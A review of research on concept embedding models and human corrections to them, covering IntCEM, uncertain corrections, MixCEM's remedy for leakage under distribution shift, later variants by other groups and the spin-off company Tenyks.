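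IntCEM's loss rewards improvement after a correction, so it may encourage alignment leakage even more than the CEM's loss does. Parisini and colleagues did not test IntCEM for this leakage.

IntCEM also learns from corrections that are always right, which is a problem for a system meant to work with people, who make mistakes. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues deliberately gave it wrong corrections, a handful cut its accuracy drastically, and the damage was worse when the learned policy chose which concepts to correct. Ordinary CEMs coped somewhat better.

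### Helpers who are unsure

Earlier in 2023, *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, by Collins, Raman and colleagues including Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, had challenged the assumption that the helper is always certain and correct. A doctor may not be sure whether an x-ray shows a lesion, and nobody can tell the shape of a tail that is behind a branch. In the study, the helper can therefore replace a concept's predicted probability with their own, such as 0.7, rather than with a plain yes or no.

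To control the amount of uncertainty, Collins and colleagues built a dataset called UMNIST. Each example has ten images of a handwritten 0 or 1, the concepts are the digits' identities, and the task is to count the 1s. A setting $\delta$ between 0 and 1 controls the uncertainty in the labels. The label for a 1 is a random number between $1-\delta$ and 1, and the label for a 0 is a random number between 0 and $\delta$. Each image is blended to match its label, so a digit labeled 0.7 is a blend of 70% of a 1 and 30% of a 0.

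CBMs and CEMs trained on labels with no uncertainty gained significantly less from corrections that were even slightly uncertain, and for CEMs the drop was sharp by $\delta = 0.6$. When the models had concept labels for only half the digits, correcting a CBM made it less accurate, and uncertainty made this worse. Some loss is unavoidable because an uncertain answer contains less information. But training on uncertain labels recovered part of the loss, so the models had also been making poor use of the information they got. CEMs trained with $\delta$ at 0.2 or 0.4 handled uncertain corrections better than CEMs trained on labels with no uncertainty, though too much uncertainty in training did harm.

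The results were less clear for real uncertainty in CheXpert, a chest x-ray dataset in which about 5% of the concept labels are marked as uncertain. Training on those marks made little difference, perhaps because there are so few. But when the simulated helper entered an uncertain finding, any non-zero value worked better than 0, which makes the finding look the same as an absent one.

The people who first labelled the birds marked each answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Collins and colleagues had to convert these marks into numbers for the model, and the results could change dramatically depending on the number they chose for "probably". The marks also don't show what the person was unsure about. Someone who calls a beak "probably" dagger-shaped may be unsure whether it is dagger-shaped or pointed, but certain it isn't round. Spreading the doubt over every shape, including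 round, could make corrections much less useful.

Collins and colleagues therefore collected finer labels. They recruited 89 people through Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform, and showed each two bird photographs. For all 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour or beak shape, participants picked the plausible options and dragged bars to show how likely each one was. This produced 4,984 sets of probabilities, released as CUB-S. Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence roughly matched how often they were right, though the many easy zeros for rare colours such as purple make calibration look better than it otherwise would. Participants tended to put small probabilities too low and large ones too high, a regular pattern that could in principle be corrected for.

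Even when Skyline chose the concepts, the accuracy of CEMs rose quickly at first and then fell, because some of the remaining human answers changed correct predictions to wrong ones. Models trained on the older "probably" labels lost less accuracy, but training did not remove the problem. In a news item from Gonville & Caius College (2023), co-author Matthew Barker said the work in some ways "raised more questions than it answered".

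The CUB-S study is the only part of this line of work that tests corrections in which real people expressed doubt, and even there nobody worked with a model. The original bird labellers and the CUB-S participants labelled photographs in advance, and the researchers later replayed their answers as corrections. The models reliably got about half the CUB-S photographs wrong, so the results may overstate the difficulty of a typical case. CUB-S also covers at most 178 of the 11,788 bird photographs, and extending it would take a lot of annotators' time, because giving probabilities takes them substantially longer than answering yes or no.

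### Leakage poisoning

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025), Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that corrections often helped CEMs and other models with leakage much less when there was a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is used on and its training data. Corrections ought to be especially valuable in this situation, because an expert can often still see a red wing in a grainy photograph.

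They added black and white specks to up to 10% of the values in each image. A plain CBM's accuracy on the birds fell from 71.0% to 14.4%. With every concept corrected, it reached 98.0% on both clean and noisy photographs, because the corrections replace all the concept scores with fixed values and nothing from the image reaches the label predictor.

In a CEM, a correction selects one of two vectors that the network computed from the noisy picture. The selected vector can therefore be unlike anything the label predictor was trained on, even if the concept is right. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. Their clearest evidence comes from testing a different model, the post-hoc CBM, with and without a side channel from the image to the label. With every bird concept corrected, the version without the side channel was about 84% accurate on both clean and noisy photographs.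 The version with it was 88.1% accurate on clean photographs and 50.3% accurate on noisy ones.

Their proposed solution, MixCEM, splits each vector into a fixed part and a part that depends on the picture:

$$\mathbf{c}_i^{\pm} = \bar{\mathbf{c}}_i^{\pm} + (1 - H(\hat{p}_i))\, r_i^{\pm}(\mathbf{x})$$

The global vector $\bar{\mathbf{c}}_i^{\pm}$ is the same for every picture, while the residual $r_i^{\pm}(\mathbf{x})$ can hold leaked information about the individual picture. $H(\hat{p}_i)$ is the model's uncertainty about the concept, from 0 (certain) to 1 (completely uncertain). The model keeps about 92% of the residual at a predicted probability of 0.99, 53% at 0.9, and none at 0.5. Noisy pictures tend to make the concept predictions less certain, so the model tends to keep less of the residual for them. After training, a further step adjusts the probabilities to reflect the model's real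 error rate more closely.

Two additions to training make the fixed part useful on its own. MixCEM randomly drops residuals, so the label predictor learns to predict labels without them. The loss also includes a term for the model's error when it predicts the label from the global vectors alone, using the true concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested MixCEM on birds, faces, 50 kinds of animals, and small images of everyday objects, again with simulated corrections. On clean pictures without corrections, it came within about two percentage points of the best concept model's accuracy on every task. With corrections, its advantage on altered pictures was often large:

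- On noisy animal pictures with only nine concepts, MixCEM improved on CEMs by up to about 48% and on IntCEMs by up to about 41%.
- On pictures shrunk to a quarter of their size, it led both by up to about 20 percentage points with every concept corrected.
- In a digit-adding task that switched from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, it beat the CEM by about 31 points (area under the ROC curve), IntCEM by 7 and a probabilistic CBM by 3. The CEM had trained badly on this task, so the smaller gaps are more informative.

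Without corrections, MixCEM is only slightly more robust than the CEM. With 22 concepts, both models classified about 75% of clean bird photographs correctly. When noise affected 5% of the values in the photographs, MixCEM got 29.7% right and the CEM got 24.1%. In another test, each species had a characteristic background in training and a different one in testing. With all 112 concepts and no corrections, several models that leak less, including the plain CBM, did better than MixCEM on this test.

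The researchers also set a minimum standard for a corrected model, which should be at least as accurate as a classifier that receives only the corrected concepts. MixCEM usually met this standard on noisy pictures. The main exception was the everyday objects, whose concept labels came from CLIP, an image-and-text model, instead of from people. Such labels avoid the cost of human annotation, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues blame errors in these labels for the poor result.

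MixCEM's results suggest that parts of IntCEM's training procedure may be unnecessary. On clean pictures, MixCEM responded to corrections at least as well as IntCEM, without simulating sequences of corrections or learning a policy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to the extra loss term, which penalises the model for being wrong when all its concepts are right. This is consistent with IntCEM's own tests, where the learned policy added little to training on most tasks. However, Verghese and colleagues' results with Hybrid CBMs suggest that the loss term may not be enough when a person corrects only some of the concepts.

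The title of Espinosa Zarlenga's thesis, *HelpWanted: Robust Concept Interventions for Interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, seems to combine two aims, asking for help and still being able to use it when conditions change. MixCEM achieves the second only in part. When the concept set is incomplete, corrections don't always restore accuracy on altered pictures to its level on clean ones. The filter also depends on the model being unsure, so a shift that leaves the model confident but wrong would let the misleading residual through. Experts also can't correct a concept when the picture is too degraded for them to recognise it.

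## How other researchers took up and changed the methods

IntCEM and MixCEM both build on the CEM, but largely the same people wrote all three papers, so they are weak evidence of influence on anyone else. Use of the methods by researchers with no ties to the group is better evidence than use by members who move elsewhere, since most researchers keep developing their own ideas wherever they work.

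### Where the group's members took the ideas

Espinosa Zarlenga, now at Oxford, and Barbiero, now at IBM Research, still write together. They taught interpretable deep learning in 2025 and 2026. Jamnik has taught a master's course on explainable AI at Cambridge since 2024. She and her team designed its 16 hours of lectures and practicals.

Some follow-up papers deal with cause and effect. A CEM cannot represent one concept causing another, such as an infection causing a fever. Gabriele Dominici's paper on causal concept embedding models, apparently now called *Causal Concept Graph Models*, addresses "causal opacity", meaning that a person cannot tell which of a model's internal steps drive which others. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) lists Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga, but not Jamnik, among Dominici's six co-authors on the paper.

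In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, including Barbiero, arrange the concepts according to a model of real-world causes, because a model whose steps are visible can still be wrong about the world. They found that this made corrections more effective than in standard concept-based models, with no loss of accuracy.

Researchers have also extended concept embeddings from images to text. *Linearly-Interpretable Concept Embedding Models for Text Analysis* (2024) measured how much a prediction changes when a concept changes, on datasets that include restaurant reviews. The embedding models' predictions depended more on the concepts than the CBMs' predictions did. This is a good result only because every concept in these datasets was relevant to the answer, so the tests included no misleading concept that a model should ignore.

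Lucie Charlotte Magister works on concepts in graph neural networks, which process data about linked items, such as atoms in a molecule. A useful concept in a molecule might be a ring of atoms. She co-wrote the Deep Concept Reasoner paper with Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, and Kazhdan's thesis also covered graphs, so she and Jamnik's students probably influenced each other.

### A definition of interpretability

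The most ambitious of these later papers tries to define what the whole field is about. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, with Jamnik as one of two senior authors, argue that existing definitions do not tell anyone how to build an interpretable model. In theirs, a model $m$ is interpretable to a person if

$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

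where $\tau$ translates the model's variables into human terms and $h$ is the person's own reasoning. You can run the model and translate its answer, or translate the input and work out the answer yourself, and you should end up in the same place.

Their example uses pictures of the digits 0 and 1. The model receives two values, which translate as "is a one" and "is red". For a black 0, both values are 0, and the model outputs 1, which translates as "even". A person told "not a one, not red" also concludes "even", which matches the model's translated output.

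Under this definition, interpretability is a matter of degree, since the routes may agree for some inputs and not for others. It also depends on the person. But checking it directly is hopeless, because $D$ yes-or-no inputs can occur in $2^D$ combinations. (Barbiero and colleagues write that 100 black-or-white pixels already give more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. That is wrong, since $2^{100}$ is about $10^{30}$ and the usual estimate for atoms is around $10^{80}$, but nobody could check $10^{30}$ cases either.)

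Concepts are meant to make the check manageable. If a small set of concepts contains all the information about the label, a person can check combinations of those concepts and ignore the pixels. The translation also has to be sound, meaning that a word and its translation refer to the same objects. For example, "red" can be translated as the Latin *rubrum* but not as *unum* ("one").

There are two difficulties with this. The condition on the concepts is essentially the completeness condition, which Espinosa Zarlenga himself argues concept sets rarely meet in practice. The set of concepts also has to be very small. The 112 bird concepts have $2^{112}$ possible combinations, more than the 100 pixels do, so a practical check also needs the model to have a simple structure.

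Under this definition, a CEM that leaks is also only partly interpretable to someone who reasons only from its concept values. It can give different labels to two pictures with identical values, and that person cannot match the model on both. The paper comes with an open-source library for building interpretable models, which could spread the group's methods more widely than the definition does.

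### Tenyks

Three of Jamnik's students launched a startup based on explainable AI methods, according to her CV. The CV doesn't name the company, but it is almost certainly Tenyks. According to *Advancing AI*, published by Cambridge Enterprise, the university's commercialisation arm, Botty Dimanov, Dmitry Kazhdan and Maleakhi Wijaya founded Tenyks. Dimanov came up with the original invention during his doctorate. Kazhdan and Wijaya then spent two and a half years working out its practical uses as part of their doctoral and master's work. Wijaya is now one of Jamnik's doctoral students.

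Tenyks went through the startup programme Y Combinator in summer 2021 and raised $3.4 million in 2022. Its first product helped engineers find out why image-recognition systems failed. Dimanov, the chief executive, said one engineer had used it to trace the causes of 80% of an algorithm's failures. At that point the company had five pilot users and planned to grow to 12 staff.

Tenyks's product has since moved away from explaining models. A later page from Cambridge Enterprise describes a search engine for images and video. *AI video saves stores* (Frost, 2025) reported that by October 2025 Tenyks was selling analysis of security-camera footage to shops and hospitality firms, with subscriptions from £100 a month. The company's description on the website of NRF, the American retail trade body, is about faster service and higher productivity in restaurants and shops.

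Tenyks clearly came out of the group. According to Y Combinator's profile, its technology came from nine publications and a patented invention from the founders' doctoral research. But the company started before the CEM paper appeared, and none of these accounts mentions concept embeddings or concept interventions. Tenyks is therefore only weak evidence that the concept methods found commercial use, though it is evidence that Jamnik's students could turn research into a business.

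### Groups that changed the CEM

Several groups outside the Cambridge circle have worked with concept vectors. In *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) replaced fixed vectors with probability distributions, so that the model can represent uncertainty about a concept. According to the summary of their results in *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026), the model's uncertainty rose when something hid the relevant part of the picture, and higher uncertainty went with lower accuracy. Also in 2023, Collins and colleagues studied uncertainty in the person correcting the model.

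In *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Xu, Qin and colleagues in Hong Kong and the United States wanted a correction to one concept to affect related concepts. If a person corrects a CBM or a CEM to show that a bird has a yellow breast, the model's prediction for "yellow belly" does not change. They kept the CEM's blend of two vectors for each concept, but used the same two vectors for every picture.

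They also changed how the model reaches an answer. It gives every combination of picture $x$, concepts $c$ and label $y$ a score called an energy:

$$E(x,c,y) = E_{\text{class}}(x,y) + \lambda_c E_{\text{concept}}(x,c) + \lambda_g E_{\text{global}}(c,y)$$

The three terms measure the mismatch between the label and the picture, between the concepts and the picture, and between the label and the concepts. The model searches for the concepts and label with the lowest total. When a person sets "yellow breast" to true, the best values for the other concepts can change.

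This model got all 112 concepts right for 71.3% of the birds, against 39.6% for the CEM. The cleaned bird labels inflate this figure somewhat, since a model that recognises the species can fill in all the concepts at once. After concepts were corrected, though, it named the species less accurately than either the plain CBM or the CEM with RandInt. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the strict bottlenecks of the other two models. Another likely cause is that the energy term linking the picture directly to the label stays the same however many concepts a person corrects.

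*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024), from ETH Zurich, addresses the same problem without the CEM's vectors. Its model learns how the concept scores vary together. If the scores for yellow breast and yellow belly vary by the same amount and have a correlation of 0.8, a correction that raises the first by 2 also raises the second by 1.6. The label predictor receives only yes-or-no concept values, a restriction meant to prevent leakage.

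Vandenhirtz and colleagues used the CEM only as a comparison. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of everyday objects, it had the lowest concept accuracy of the five models and the highest task accuracy. They suspected leakage, since the concepts alone were not enough to identify the object. They also found that the CEM gained less from corrections than their own model, but they had switched off RandInt so that no model would have special training for corrections. Switching it off was reasonable for comparing architectures, but it made the result a poor test of the CEM trained as its designers intended.

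In *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore tried to fix flaws in the CEM. They found that changing the background behind a bird often changed a CEM's vectors for that bird considerably. Vectors for the same concept also varied a lot from bird to bird.

Their model, RECEM, adds two things to training. A second network is trained to separate background and other irrelevant features from the concept vectors. When a concept is present, training also mixes its vector with the average vector for that concept across many pictures, which makes the concept's vectors more alike. MixCEM, published the same year, also uses shared vectors but keeps them after training.

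Task accuracy without corrections:

| Paper | Use of the CEM | Test | CEM | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Keeps the blend of two vectors | Birds | 79.6% | 81.2% |
| Vandenhirtz and colleagues | Comparison only | Birds | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| Vandenhirtz and colleagues | Comparison only | Everyday objects | 72.2% | 71.7% |
| Cai and colleagues | Starting point | Birds | 79.0% | 79.8% |
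| Cai and colleagues | Starting point | Birds, random new backgrounds | 60.2% | 64.1% |

The groups trained their models differently, so only figures in the same row are comparable. On ordinary bird photographs, none of the new models beat the CEM by as much as two percentage points. RECEM beats the CEM by more on new backgrounds, but it still scores almost 16 points lower there than on ordinary photographs.

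RECEM also scored 93.2 on the Cambridge group's concept alignment score for birds, against 86.1 for the CEM. Part of that gain may arise because RECEM's training pulls vectors for the same concept together, and the score is higher when those vectors are close. Cai and colleagues found that RECEM gained more from corrections than the other models they tested, but they did not test IntCEM, the obvious comparison.

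### Correcting a network built without concepts

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, also at ETH Zurich, asked whether people could correct an ordinary network whose builders had never used concepts. They had doctors in mind. A doctor who sees a fracture on a chest x-ray should be able to enter that finding and get a revised answer. Their method has three steps:

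1. Using a small set of examples with concept labels, train a simple predictor $q$, called a probe, to read the concepts from the activity $z$ in one of the network's layers.
2. When a person supplies concept values $c'$, search for new activity $z'$ that is close to the original but from which the probe reads the person's values.
3. Feed $z'$ into the rest of the network to get a new prediction.

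The search in the second step minimises

$$\lambda\, L_c(q(z'), c') + d(z, z')$$

where $L_c$ is the mismatch between the probe's reading and the person's values, $d$ is the distance from the original activity, and $\lambda$ sets how much the mismatch counts.

The first step resembles CME, but these corrections change the network's own answer, not just the answer of a copy extracted from it. They work only if the network's activity reflects the concepts and the probe reads them accurately.

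Laguna and colleagues call a network more "intervenable" the more such corrections reduce its error. They made networks more intervenable by retraining the later layers to give the right answer from the edited activity. On artificial data, this worked with as few as 50 labelled examples. When the concept set was incomplete, the retrained network remained more accurate than a CBM and responded better to corrections than it had before retraining. The CEM offers much the same benefit.

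The main medical test used MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest x-rays. The task was to decide whether an x-ray showed any finding, and the concepts were 13 more specific labels from radiologists' reports. Correcting the original network did not help, but correcting it after retraining did. The retrained network did better than a CBM even without corrections, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.808 against 0.765. This is a fairly easy test of corrections, since one confirmed finding nearly settles whether there are any. The corrections came from the dataset's labels, so no doctor worked with the model.

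Retraining on corrected activity has the same purpose as IntCEM's rehearsed corrections, but there is no sign that one led to the other. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* cites Margeloiu and colleagues and Collins and colleagues, but not CME, the CEM or IntCEM. Laguna and colleagues suggest, as future work, learning which concepts to correct while retraining the network, much as IntCEM had already done. All four authors also worked on the stochastic models paper, which came out a few months later and cites IntCEM.

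### Did the field need Cambridge?

The field may instead have grown mainly out of Koh and colleagues' 2020 paper, with several groups then working in parallel. This explanation has good support, because all five of the independent papers above start from that paper's CBM, and the idea of correcting a concept also comes from it.

Even some technical details come directly from the 2020 work of Koh and colleagues. In CBMs that pass on raw scores, they corrected a concept by setting its score to the 5th or 95th percentile of the values seen in training. Vandenhirtz and colleagues pointed out that if the model's score is already more extreme than that, this correction moves it in the wrong direction, along with the scores of related concepts. They designed a new rule to prevent this.

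Other groups also worked on the Cambridge group's problems, using methods that don't depend on concept embeddings. According to Vandenhirtz and colleagues, Havasi and colleagues (2022) tackled leakage by passing on only yes-or-no concepts and having the model predict each concept partly from the ones before it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues turned trained networks into CBMs. Oikarinen and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 to propose the concepts and CLIP to label them.

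Xu and colleagues borrow the CEM paper's formula, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues use it as a baseline. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes it among related work, and *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes it in a reference list alongside IntCEM. A citation count would weigh all of these equally, along with citations by the group's own members, so it could not settle how much the paper influenced other researchers. It also could not show whether someone else would soon have had the same idea.

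The best evidence against the rival explanation is that Xu and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both blend two vectors for each concept, as the CEM does, and both discuss the CEM as earlier work. The evidence for IntCEM is much weaker. None of the independent papers builds on it or tests against it, and Laguna and colleagues developed a similar kind of training without citing it.
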